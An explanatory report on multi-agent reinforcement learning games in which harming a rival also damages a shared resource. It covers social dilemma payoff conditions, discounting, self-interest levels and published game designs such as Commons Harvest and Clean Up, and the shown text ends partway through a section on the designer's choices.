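# Games in which harming others damages a shared resource, and what they show about defection in AI agents

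## What is a shared-consequence game?

In a shared-consequence game, a move that harms another player also damages a resource that the mover depends on. For example, four players might live off one orchard, each picking apples for itself and carrying a beam that can knock a rival out of the game for a while. A player who hits a rival has less competition for the ripe apples nearby. But the beam also kills any tree in its path, and a dead tree bears no more apples for anyone, including the shooter.

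Researchers who train artificial agents use games roughly like this to study when agents harm one another and when they hold back. "Shared-consequence game" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Most of the relevant work uses the names "sequential social dilemma" and "commons game", and few published games have exactly the orchard's rules. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes the closest well-known relative, in which agents pick apples and can use a beam to remove one another for 25 steps. That beam acts only on players, and the orchard game adds the dying trees.

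### What a learning agent maximises

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, and what it learns from is a number. Its *reward* is the number it receives at each step: in the orchard, 1 for picking an apple and 0 otherwise. Its *return* is the quantity that training pushes upward, the sum of its rewards with later ones counted for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less, since it multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. For player *i*, counting from the present step:

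Vᵢ = rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + …

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used a default discount factor of 0.99 in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. With that discount, an apple a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, and one five hundred steps away counts for less than a hundredth. So the later a dead tree's apples would have ripened, the less their loss reduces the shooter's discounted reward.

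A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. "Fire at any rival within range" is a policy, and so is "walk to the nearest ripe apple and never fire". The setting is a *Markov game*, a game of many steps in which the players' joint actions change the state of the world and each player gets its own reward. In the orchard, the state is where everyone stands, which trees are alive and which apples are ripe. Each player usually sees only the part of the orchard near it.

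If a rival loses twenty apples to a shot and the shooter loses none, the rival's return falls but the shooter's stays the same, because the sum above contains only the shooter's own apples. Training therefore pushes the policy neither towards that shot nor away from it, and the same would hold if the rival had lost two hundred apples. Economists call an effect on others that does not enter the actor's own reward an *externality*. The learning method does not correct for it. Leibo and colleagues trained their agents independently, which means that each one treats the others as part of a changing environment. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still describes standard decentralised training as a process in which agents update their policies only to gain as much reward as possible.

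Researchers can use a game called Coins to measure a selfish learner's indifference to harming others. Two players collect coins of two colours, one colour for each player. Under the rules in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of games for evaluating multi-agent learning, a player gains 1 for taking any coin and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a selfish learner picks a coin of its own colour with probability 0.5, as expected if colour made no difference to it. None of the agents tested for *Melting Pot 2.0* learned to cooperate in Coins either, but that is weaker evidence of indifference. The testers did not tune their methods carefully, and some variants learned from the players' pooled reward, so indifference may not be the whole explanation.

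Would it help if the agent could see the harm? Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, ran a small experiment that bears on this. One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, has none and can do nothing about it. Each has an energy level that is either high or low, and a high level drops to low with probability 0.1 at each step. The Possessor can eat or pass the food across, and its reward depends on keeping its energy high. Yoshida and Man compared four versions:

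- the Possessor knows nothing of the Partner's energy;
- it observes the Partner's energy;
- it does not observe the Partner's energy, but the Partner's shortfall counts, at half weight, as its own;
- it both observes the shortfall and has it counted.

Across twenty training runs of each version, only the Possessors whose own state included the Partner's shortfall learned to pass food regularly. Observing the shortfall alone changed almost nothing. The setting is very simple, and the paper's analysis shows that eating is always the best move for a Possessor that regulates only itself, so a selfish Possessor could hardly have learned anything else. Still, the experiment separates the effect of knowing about a loss from the effect of having a stake in it. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) found the same pattern with a different kind of controller, which plans ahead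 by scoring its own predicted internal state, and the helping disappeared when the coupling was removed.

For this kind of agent, a "consequence" is a change in its own return. The agent bears the consequences of a shot if the shot makes its return smaller than it would otherwise have been. This implies nothing about whether the agent feels anything. Sanyal disclaims any finding about empathy or consciousness, and the argument doesn't need one.

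### Greed, fear and the four inequalities

The possibility of harm does not by itself make a game a dilemma. If shooting gains nobody anything, players who care only for their own apples will leave one another alone. The standard test starts from two players who each choose once between cooperating and defecting. In the orchard, cooperating would mean leaving the beam alone and defecting would mean using it to clear rivals away. Four payoffs describe the game:

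- *R*, the reward that each gets if both cooperate;
- *P*, the punishment that each gets if both defect;
- *T*, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator;
- *S*, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector.

Leibo and colleagues require these payoffs to meet four conditions, which they take from the sociologists Macy and Flache. The table below applies them to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, and to two milder games.

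| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma (R=3, S=0, T=4, P=1) | Chicken (R=3, S=1, T=4, P=0) | Stag Hunt (R=4, S=0, T=3, P=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. R > P | 3 > 1 | 3 > 0 | 4 > 1 |
| 2. R > S | 3 > 0 | 3 > 1 | 4 > 0 |
| 3. 2R > T + S | 6 > 4 | 6 > 5 | 8 > 3 |
| 4. Greed: T > R, *or* | 4 > 3 | 4 > 3 | fails |
| fear: P > S | 1 > 0 | fails | 1 > 0 |

The first two conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection and better than being exploited. The third makes cooperating throughout better for the two players than taking turns exploiting each other, which would give them more if T + S were larger than 2R. The fourth gives players a reason to defect, which can be greed, fear or both. With *greed*, a player does better by defecting when the other cooperates. With *fear*, a player does better by defecting when the other defects. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, so defection is the better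 reply whatever the other player does. Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt has only fear.

Greed and fear name inequalities between numbers, and an agent can act on either without having an inner state like greed or fear. The test is still used. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) restates it almost unchanged, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) writes it out separately for each player to cover games in which one player can gain more than the other.

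Dying trees lower T, because the shooter now eats from a smaller orchard, and they lower P even more, because both players fire. Once T drops below R, greed is no longer a reason to shoot. Fear may be harder to remove, because the victim eats from the same smaller orchard, so S falls too. How much each payoff changes depends on how much of the damage falls on the player who caused it.

### Why cooperation belongs to policies

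A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma chooses "cooperate" or "defect", but no move in the orchard game is labeled as either. A step to the left may bring a player nearer to an apple or into line for a shot, and a shot may hit only grass. Some players fire constantly and others once in a thousand steps, so it would be odd to sort them by any one move. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperation" and "defection" to policies.

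To classify policies as cooperative or defecting, one chooses a measure of behaviour, such as how often a policy fires a beam, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set. One then takes a cooperative and a defecting policy and calculates the expected returns for each pairing. Two cooperators each get R, two defectors each get P, and in a mixed pair the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. A *sequential social dilemma* is a Markov game together with these two sets of policies, where the four returns satisfy the four social dilemma inequalities from at least one state of the game.

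In a matrix game, a player can always carry out whichever option it picks. In a game with many steps, an agent has to learn how to defect. In the orchard game, for example, it must learn to aim at a moving target, whereas peaceful picking hardly depends on the rival. An agent may therefore fail to defect only because it has not yet learned how.

Four payoffs are not enough to define a social dilemma with more than two players. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) extends the definition by comparing the average payoff of cooperators with that of defectors. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead sets three conditions. The players' total return must be higher when any given player cooperates than when it defects. Every player must prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. Finally, every player must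 get a higher return by defecting against at least one combination of the others' policies, so a game can qualify even if a player does better by defecting only against certain opponents.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The orchard is also a *common-pool resource*. Under the usual definition, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and four co-authors gave in 1999, it is hard to keep users out of such a resource, and what one user takes leaves less for the others. Fisheries, groundwater and grazing land are familiar cases. Perolat and colleagues also distinguish between stock and flow. In the orchard, the living trees are the stock and the apples are the flow, so damaging the trees now means fewer apples later.

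Hardin (1968) gives the classic argument about such resources in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He asks the reader to imagine a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal to his herd receives all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1. The extra animal also overgrazes the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so his part is only "a fraction of -1". His gain exceeds his loss, so he adds the animal, and then another. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and the pasture is ruined. Hardin saw pollution as the same calculation in reverse. A factory owner puts waste into a river because his share of the harm is smaller than the cost of cleaning the waste first. Hardin thought private property averts the tragedy where a resource can be fenced. Air and water cannot be, so for them he recommended laws and taxes, which he described as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed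 upon".

The shooter in the orchard is more like the polluter than the herdsman, because the dead trees are a by-product of something else it gains from. It differs from both because it harms a particular rival directly, whereas Hardin's herdsman harms his neighbours only through the pasture. Part of the harm then comes back to the shooter through the damaged orchard.

Perolat and colleagues also trained a single agent alone among the apples, using the same learning method as for the others. It learned to harvest sustainably because it bore the whole loss from overpicking.

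Ostrom, Burger and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Commons* that tragedies of the commons are "real, but not inevitable". They accept that open access to a valuable resource leads to its degradation, but dispute Hardin's prediction that users cannot escape this outcome. They argue that his prediction assumes everyone is selfish, follows no norms and maximises short-run results, and that neither field research nor laboratory experiments support it when people can communicate, punish one another or make new rules. Their example is the grasslands of northern China, Mongolia and southern Siberia. Mongolia had let herders keep their traditional group property, with large seasonal movements between pastures, and about a tenth of its share of the land was degraded. About three quarters was degraded in the Russian part, where the state had imposed settled collectives, and more than a third in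 the Chinese part, which had been collectivised and then privatised. The regions differ in more than their property rules, so the comparison cannot establish the cause, but it is evidence against the idea that only the state or private owners can preserve a commons.

Independently trained agents closely resemble the people in Hardin's model by design, except that an agent with a discount factor near 1 gives weight to the fairly distant future. Each agent learns only from its own reward, and none can bargain or pass a rule unless the game includes moves for doing so. Hardin's model is therefore a better guide to the default behaviour of such agents than to that of Mongolian herders. Perolat and colleagues nonetheless suggest that trial-and-error learning may itself promote sustainable use if there is some way to keep others out.

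### Two ways of tying harm to the resource

A designer can make the harmful act itself damage the shared resource, as the beam does in the orchard. Alternatively, the designer can make the resource shrink whenever any player suffers a loss. In the orchard, some trees would then die whether the loss came from a beam, a rival blocking the path or an accident.

If only the beam kills trees, an agent has reason to be careful only with the beam, and it can still starve a rival by standing in the way without killing any trees. If trees die whenever a player suffers a loss, the agent has reason to avoid other harmful moves too, and the designer doesn't have to list them all in advance. The agent also has reason to prevent losses it didn't cause, which is closer to helping than to restraint. But trees then die for many reasons unrelated to the agent's own actions, so it is harder for the agent to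 learn which of its moves killed them. The designer must also decide what counts as a loss. If it includes getting fewer apples because a rival is quicker, the rule punishes ordinary competition.

In some published games, players can destroy sources of reward. In Territory, from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), players claim blocks of wall that yield reward. They can remove rivals with a beam, which also permanently destroys any block it hits twice. However, a claimed block rewards only its claimant, so a player can destroy a rival's block without losing any reward. In Externality Mushrooms, one of the games that Willis and colleagues study, orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Any player can eat a red mushroom for a reward of 1, so the player who triggers the destruction may also lose potential reward.

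Games in which every loss depletes a common pool are much harder to find. The closest design is Yoshida and Man's coupling, in which the Partner's shortfall directly affects the Possessor's own state, immediately and at a fixed weight. If the loss passed through a shared orchard instead, it would take effect later and affect every player who eats there.

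## How much of the damage must return to the player who causes it?

Suppose a player in the orchard shoots a rival and kills a tree. The shooter gains *g*, the extra apples it can pick while the rival is away. The victim loses *h*, the apples it would have picked in that time. The orchard loses *D*, the apples the dead tree would have borne. If *n* players eat equally from the orchard, each loses *D*/*n*, including the shooter and the victim.

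The shooter's return therefore changes by g − D/n. The other players together lose the victim's h and their own part of the tree, which comes to h + D − D/n. Adding the two changes gives the result for the whole group, g − h − D. The shot pays the shooter if g is larger than D/n, and it leaves the group worse off if g is smaller than h + D. The players face a dilemma when both are true:

D/n < g < h + D

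Hardin's herdsman is the special case in which h is zero.

In a hypothetical example, the shooter gains g = 3, the target loses h = 4, and damage of D = 10 to the shared resource is split equally among all players, including the shooter. The group has a net loss of 11 regardless of its size. With five players, the shooter's share of the damage is 2, so it comes out 1 ahead. With four, its share is 2.5, and it still comes out 0.5 ahead. With three, its share is about 3.33, which leaves it about 0.33 worse off.

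The *share of damage borne* is the fraction of the damage that falls on the player who caused it. It equals 1/n when all n players lose equally. Harming a rival leaves a player worse off once this share is larger than g/D, which is 0.3 in the example. The victim's loss h does not affect this threshold, so damage to the orchard does not deter an act that badly hurts a rival but barely damages the trees.

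### Adding players

The example keeps D at 10 regardless of the number of players, as when a beam kills one tree. Each new player then shares the loss, so the shooter loses less. But some damage harms every user by the same amount, however many there are. If the beam fouled a well and each player lost 2, a sixth player would add 2 to the total damage without reducing the shooter's loss. The shooter would gain 1 with five players or with fifty, while the group's loss would grow with each added player.

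Group size alone therefore does not determine how strong the temptation is. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* makes a similar distinction for human players. In a public goods game, players pay into a fund that grows by some factor and is returned to everyone in equal parts. If contributors get back the same amount for each unit they pay in, whatever the group size, the paper's model predicts that contributions rise with the number of players. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, the same model predicts that cooperation falls as the number of players grows. These predictions are about people who play once, so they do not carry over directly to trained agents.

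### When the damage arrives late

So far we have counted the loss at full value. Suppose instead that the tree would not have borne its ten apples for another 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, those apples are worth only 3.66 at the moment of the shot. Each of three players then loses 1.22, and the shooter still comes out 1.78 ahead. The shooter also gains overall with two players. Not shooting would be better for the shooter only if it bore more than 82% of the damage. With three players, the damage deters shooting only if it arrives within about 10 steps.

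The discount factor also limits how much a permanent loss can weigh. Imagine a tree that ripens one apple every ten steps on average and would go on doing so for ever. Its value at a discount factor of 0.99 is

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10,

which is the D of the example. At 0.999 the same tree is worth 100, and shooting would not pay in any group of up to 33 players. At 0.9 it is worth 1, and no sharing rule could make its death outweigh a gain of 3. The tree is the same in all three cases, so a designer who changes only the discount factor can turn a deterrent on or off.

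A known end to the game has a similar effect, because a tree that dies shortly before the end would have produced few more apples. In the three-player version with a discount factor of 0.99, a shot leaves the shooter better off during the last 229 steps, if the agent can tell how much time remains. *Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems* reports the same pattern in simulations of people harvesting a shared resource. Simulated users who disregarded future returns soon exhausted the resource. Giving the future more weight slowed the overuse or even reversed it, but cooperation still declined as the end approached.

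*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) examines how delay, the size of the loss and the number of players together affect cooperation. Its model, as described in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), is a game in which players' actions change the chance that the environment moves from one state to another. If the collapse is severe enough and far enough off, greater concern for the future can turn a tragedy of the commons into a coordination game, where players want to cooperate if others do. It can even make cooperation the better choice whatever others do. In other conditions, strong concern for the future does not help. With many players, the size of collapse needed to change the game approaches a fixed amount per player. Likewise, the inequality above requires D/n to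 exceed g, so doubling the number of players doubles the damage needed.

A learner can discount a later loss correctly only if it has worked out how much its action will lose it. This requires *credit assignment*, which means tracing a later reward or loss to the action that caused it, and it gets harder as the delay grows. Willis and colleagues met the problem in the game Externality Mushrooms. A green mushroom gives a reward of 2 divided among all five players, so the eater gets 0.4, compared with 1 for a red one. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Players who eat green ones therefore gain later, when others eat the new growth, and even a selfish player does better by choosing green. Agents trained with a standard method, Proximal Policy Optimisation, ate almost nothing but red mushrooms unless the researchers introduced the other players gradually. An agent may miss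 a delayed loss in the same way, and shoot even though this lowers its own return.

### The self-interest level

A yes-or-no test of whether harm pays gives the same answer for a shooter that gains a tenth of an apple and one that gains ten. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, introduced a measure of how far apart the private and group interests are. They imagine that all players sign a contract before the game. Each keeps a fraction *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. They call this arrangement *reward exchange*, and it leaves player *i* with

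R′ᵢ = s·Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · (the sum of the other players' rewards).

At s = 1, players share none of their rewards. At s = 1/n, every player receives the group's average reward, so whatever is best for the group is best for each player. The *self-interest level* is the largest fraction of its own reward that each player can keep while cooperation is still its better choice. In a social dilemma this level is at least 1/n, because cooperation is the better choice for every player at s = 1/n. At exactly the self-interest level, a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so it must keep slightly less to have a positive reason to cooperate.

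For five players, the level without any damage to the orchard follows from the shooter's gain of 3 and the victim's loss of 4. The shooter keeps s of its gain and bears (1 − s)/4 of the loss, so the shot changes its reward by

3s − 4(1 − s)/4 = 4s − 1.

This is zero at s = 0.25. Each player would have to give away three quarters of its reward before harm stopped paying. If the beam also kills the tree, the shooter gains 1 and the others together lose 12, the victim's 4 plus four players' 2 each:

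s − 12(1 − s)/4 = 4s − 3.

Now the level is 0.75, and giving away a quarter is enough. Both results agree with the general formula that Willis and colleagues derive for a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, c/(c + d(n − 1)), where d is what a defector gains and c is what the others lose in total. In the terms of the orchard, it becomes

s* = (h + D(n − 1)/n) / (h + (n − 1)g).

| Players | Share of damage borne | Shooter's change when a tree dies | Self-interest level without damage | Self-interest level with damage |
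|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | −2.00 | 0.57 | no dilemma |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.40 | no dilemma |
| 4 | 0.25 | +0.50 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.20 | +1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.10 | +2.00 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.05 | +2.50 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Shared damage narrows the gap between private and group interest at every group size, but closes it only with two or three players. Delaying the damage reopens much of the gap. With five players, a delay of 100 steps lowers the level from 0.75 to about 0.43.

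Only part of the rise from 0.25 to 0.75 comes from the shooter's own loss. If the shooter lost 2 and no tree died, it would still gain 1 and the others would lose 4, giving a level of 0.5. The rest of the rise comes from the extra 8 that the other players lose when a tree dies. That loss makes it easier for a contract to deter the shooter, because a shot now takes more from any fraction of their rewards that the shooter holds. Without a contract, the others' loss does not deter the shooter. Five selfish players would still shoot, and each shot would reduce the group's total reward by 11 instead of 1. Making the orchard fragile therefore makes the game worse for everyone if too little of the damage falls on the shooter.

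Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, had earlier proposed a related measure. They add a fraction of the group's total payoff to each player's own and ask how large the fraction must be for a best outcome for the group to be stable, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone. The answer depends on the ratio of the departing player's gain to the group's loss. In the five-player orchard, that ratio is 3 without damage to the trees, since the shooter gains 3 and the group loses 1. With damage, it is 1/11. This measure is higher when the conflict is stronger, unlike the self-interest level, which is lower.

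Unlike the games with these modest numbers, their version of the tragedy of the commons has an infinite selfishness level. Each player chooses how much of a resource to use, and every unit is worth less as total use rises. When total use is at the best level for the group, a very small increase barely reduces the group's payoff but noticeably benefits the player who makes it. The ratio of gain to loss therefore grows without limit as the increase gets smaller. A player deciding whether to fire a shot has no similarly small option. Where players can choose how much harm to do, shared damage may prevent large excesses but still leave each player better off overusing the resource a little.

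Researchers can calculate either measure exactly only when the game is small enough to write out in full. For games with many steps, Willis and colleagues estimate the self-interest level by training agents with different values of s. Their estimate for Commons Harvest, an apple-picking game for seven players, is between 0.29 and 0.33.

### Unequal dependence on the resource

Each player bears 1/n of the damage only if all players depend on the orchard equally. Suppose that one of five players takes 40% of the apples and the other four take 15% each. The average share is still a fifth, but when a tree dies, the heavy user now loses 4 and each light user loses 1.5. Since shooting gains the shooter 3, the heavy user ends up 1 worse off by shooting, while a light user ends up 1.5 better off, compared with 1 under equal dependence. The self-interest level falls from 0.75 to about 0.68, because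 it has to be low enough to restrain every player. A player who could feed itself elsewhere would bear none of the damage and keep the full gain of 3.

When stakes are unequal, a contract may also have to give the players different shares of each other's rewards. In one of their examples, Willis and colleagues triple the rewards of one player in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. A claim on one eighteenth of the large player's reward is enough to deter the small player from defecting, because defection would gain it little and do the large player great damage. The large player needs a claim on half of the small player's reward, and can keep no more than half of its own, because its gain from defecting is almost as big as the loss it causes.

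Equal sharing can also send reward to players who have no influence on the outcome. For such cases Willis and colleagues define a *general* self-interest level, where each player can transfer different amounts to different players. It is the largest fraction of its own reward that every player can keep while the transfers still resolve the dilemma. They compare two three-player games in which a player gains 1 by defecting and gives others a total of 3 by cooperating. If the 3 is split equally between the other two, each player can keep at most 0.6 of its reward. If it all goes to the next player in a ring, each can keep 0.75 by sharing only with the neighbour whose choice affects it, and this figure does not fall as more players join. An orchard in which each beam reached only one neighbour's trees would be easier to protect than the average share of damage suggests.

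### Thresholds and joint damage

The derivation above gives every shot the same D, but many resources do not behave like that. In Commons Harvest, the probability that an apple regrows depends on how many apples remain in its patch. Picking one of many apples does little damage, but picking the last one stops the patch from ever regrowing. In Clean Up, another game that Willis and colleagues study, apples stop growing once pollution in a nearby river reaches 40%.

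A threshold can change whether shooting benefits the shooter. Suppose most shots in the five-player orchard destroy 10 apples, but the shot that kills the last healthy tree destroys 70. The shooter's share of that loss is 14 apples, far more than the 3 it gains. A player that knows where the threshold is will shoot until the next shot would cross it, then stop. If the player doesn't know, the risk can still deter it. An ordinary shot leaves it 1 apple ahead and the fatal one leaves it 11 behind, so shooting loses apples on average once the chance of killing the last healthy tree exceeds one in twelve. After that tree dies, shooting can do no further damage, so a player loses nothing by shooting to win any ripe apples that remain.

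Several players may also shoot at once. If each of the five shoots a different rival and every shot kills a tree, each player gains 3, loses 4 as a victim and loses 10 through the orchard, for a net loss of 11. A player who alone held its fire would lose 12, because it would still lose 4 from being hit and 8 from the four trees that the others killed. So although everyone bears the damage, no player can reduce its own loss by stopping alone.

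A threshold can make one player's restraint worthless to the group as well. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models several decision-makers who each choose how fast their population extracts from a common resource. Another population conserves the resource and can restore it up to a certain rate. If total extraction exceeds that rate, the resource and everyone's payoff fall to zero. When the others already extract more than that rate between them, no single decision-maker can save the resource by cutting back, so ruin is a stable outcome. In the orchard's terms, that player's contribution to D is zero, even though the players together destroy the whole resource.

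In Vahmian and Paarporn's model, the resource can be ruined, but it can also survive with all the extracting populations choosing the same rate. Its level falls as more such populations join, but under some conditions it never reaches zero, even though none of them cares about the group. The collapse that Willis and colleagues saw in Commons Harvest with five or more players is therefore a result for that game and those learners, and other commons may hold up better.

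The same difficulty arises when players have to repair a resource. In Clean Up, at least two agents must clean at the same time to reduce the pollution. A lone cleaner gives up apples and achieves little, but a second cleaner makes the work of both worthwhile. A formula that assigns each player a separate, fixed effect on the resource cannot represent this dependence between players.

### Retaliation

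The sum g − D/n also applies only if the other players go on as before. In the five-player orchard, the victim might shoot back when it returns. The first shooter would then lose 4 as a victim and another 2 through damage to the trees, or 6 in all. Since it gained only 1 from its own shot, a chance of retaliation above one in six would be enough to deter it.

But the threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the victim would otherwise hold its fire. In this example any player gains 1 by shooting, so a selfish victim would shoot whether or not it had been attacked. With three players, shooting back lowers the victim's payoff by 0.33, so it has no reason to retaliate unless it expects to gain later.

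Repeated play can give players a reason not to harm each other. Tit-for-tat, the best-known reciprocal strategy, copies whatever the other player did in the previous round, so a player who attacks in one round suffers a loss in the next. *Joint Effects of Asymmetric Payoff and Reciprocity Mechanisms on Collective Cooperation* applies the idea to users of shared water who benefit unequally. The users cooperate until someone defects, then punish the defection. This keeps cooperation stable only if the punishment outweighs the short-term gain from defecting.

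Willis and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on repeated play to deter defection. Defection may be hard to detect, and selfish players may use punishment against cooperators. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, nobody can be punished after the last round, so rational players defect in it. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The self-interest level of a simple game therefore stays the same when players repeat it a fixed number of times. Endless repetition avoids this problem but allows infinitely many stable outcomes, including bad ones.

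Changes in the resource may make retaliation more effective. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* discusses games in which players' behaviour changes the environment they face next, so a group that cooperates little may end up in a poorer one. A defector then risks both retaliation and worse conditions for everyone. Earlier studies had found that cooperation can evolve in such games even when each state of the environment, on its own, favours defection. Those studies assumed that players always know which state they are in. In the orchard, a player sees only the trees near it, so it may not know how much of the resource is left.

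## How are these games built and checked?

Most published games of this kind take place on a grid. At each step, every player moves, turns, stands still or fires a beam. The episode usually ends after 1,000 or 2,000 steps, and the map resets. The games look alike on screen, but small differences in their rules determine whether attacking a rival damages the resource, helps it or has no effect on it.

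### Apples, rivers, mushrooms and walls

In Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues introduced, two players collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. A collected apple disappears and comes back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam in a straight line, and a rival hit twice is "tagged" and leaves the game for a while. The experimenter sets the length of both delays. Tagging itself doesn't change either player's reward, so its only use is to leave more apples for the shooter. Apples come back on schedule however few remain, so the players cannot permanently deplete the supply.

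Commons Harvest changes how the apples grow back. Perolat and colleagues adapted it from experiments with human participants, and *Melting Pot 2.0* gives exact probabilities for its version. An empty square with three or more apples within a distance of two refills with probability 0.025 per step, so it stays empty for 40 steps on average. With two apples nearby the average wait is 200 steps, and with one it is 1,000. With none, the square never refills. Players can therefore slow a patch's regrowth severely well before they take its last apple. A player alone on the map has no reason to take that last apple until the episode is nearly over, but a player with rivals may take it because a rival otherwise would.

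In the human experiments, participants could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with their beam, which removes a player for 25 steps. They considered this more realistic because it acts inside the game and not just on the scores. The shooter loses only the time it spends chasing and aiming, when it could have been picking apples. *Melting Pot 2.0* has three maps: an open field, one with rooms full of apples that a single player can defend, and one with rooms that need two defenders.

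In Clean Up, waste builds up in a river, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow in a separate field. Above a certain level of waste, the apples stop growing. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) starts each episode just beyond that level, so there is nothing to eat until a player cleans the river. The cleaning action reaches only a short distance, so a player who cleans has to leave the apples to the others. In the *Melting Pot 2.0* version, a beam removes its target for 50 steps.

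Externality Mushrooms has five players and four colours of mushroom, which differ in whom they reward and how they affect the other mushrooms.

| Colour | Reward | Effect on other mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 to the eater | red may regrow (probability 0.25) |
| Green | 2 split among all five, 0.4 each | red (0.25) and green (0.4) may regrow |
| Blue | 3 split among the other four, 0.75 each | red (0.25), green (0.4) and blue (0.6) may regrow |
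| Orange | −0.1 to the eater | destroys each red with probability 0.25; red may regrow (0.25) and orange does |

Players are also frozen while they digest a mushroom, for 5 steps if it is green and 10 if it is blue. Red mushrooms take no time to digest. Uneaten mushrooms spoil, and red ones spoil soonest. Willis and colleagues describe the orange mushrooms as a means of punishment, although a player cannot use them to target a particular offender.

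In the Territory games, the resource is walls, and two hits from a beam destroy one for good. Players claim walls by painting them, and each claimed wall gives its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step. Two hits also remove a player for good, but the player's walls survive and become unclaimed. An attacker therefore does better to shoot the owner than the walls, because it can then claim the walls itself.

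### What an attack does to the resource

Hughes and colleagues divide social dilemmas into public goods dilemmas, in which a player makes a personal sacrifice to provide a shared resource, and commons dilemmas, in which a player gains by depleting one. Clean Up is a public goods dilemma, and Commons Harvest is a commons dilemma. These categories describe how players treat the resource. To identify games with shared consequences, the table sorts them by what happens to the resource when one player harms another. This sorting is original to this report.

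| Game | Harm to another player | Effect on the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | removal for a set time | none |
| Coins | taking a coin of the other's colour | none |
| Commons Harvest, removal beam | removal for 25 steps | relief, because fewer players pick |
| Commons Harvest, fining beam | loss of reward | none |
| Clean Up, removal beam | removal for 50 steps | damage if the target would have cleaned, otherwise none |
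| Territory, shot at a player | permanent removal | none, because the walls survive |
| Territory, shot at a wall | loss of the wall's income | permanent damage |
| Externality Mushrooms, orange | fewer red mushrooms to eat | damage |

Commons Harvest with a removal beam works in the opposite way to the orchard. A removed player cannot pick apples, so the patches have time to recover, which makes D negative in the notation of the five-player example. If a removal saves 10 apples that overpicking would have destroyed, and everyone shares them equally, the shooter gains 3 + 2 = 5 and the group gains 3 − 4 + 10 = 9. Shooting can therefore be good for the group, and Perolat and colleagues found that their agents sustained the apples far better when they could remove one another. Frequent shooting in this game is thus poor evidence that agents ignore damage to the resource. Hughes and colleagues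 instead use a beam that fines its target. The apples grow by the same kind of rule, but the target stays and keeps picking, so the patches don't get the recovery time that a removal would give them.

The games in which harming others does damage the resource also differ from the orchard. A player takes a small loss for eating an orange mushroom, so it has little temptation to eat one. In Clean Up, removing players does damage when they are at the river, but they are not competing for apples at that moment, so shooting them frees few apples for the shooter. Territory does tempt players, but each wall rewards only its owner.

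The Territory: Rooms map comes closer. Players start in separate rooms whose walls provide both income and protection. An invader that breaks through a wall can no longer claim it, and leaves its own room undefended while it is away. *Melting Pot 2.0* warns that such an invasion can set off a wider conflict in which everyone loses. Much of the harm to the invader would then depend on how the other players respond, which makes it less certain than a loss built into the rules. None of the games in the table has a profitable attack that automatically damages a resource every player depends on, including the attacker.

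*Melting Pot 2.0* also includes Daycare, a game in which one player's loss harms the other directly, without a resource in between. A "parent" can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, while a "child" can reach only the shrubs. If the child eats nothing for 200 steps, it drops out of the game for 100 steps, and the parent can earn no reward until it returns. A neglectful parent is thus harmed in a known way at a known time. But Daycare has only two players, and the harm comes from failing to help.

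### The designer's choices

A designer of the orchard game would first have to set the size of the damage. In Territory it is constant, and every two hits destroy one wall. An orange mushroom destroys an average of two red ones when the map has eight of them, and five when it has twenty. In Commons Harvest, picking an apple can do almost no damage to the patch or destroy it, depending on how many apples are left. A constant size makes an agent's behaviour easier to interpret, because the experimenter can calculate how much the attacker loses from each attack.

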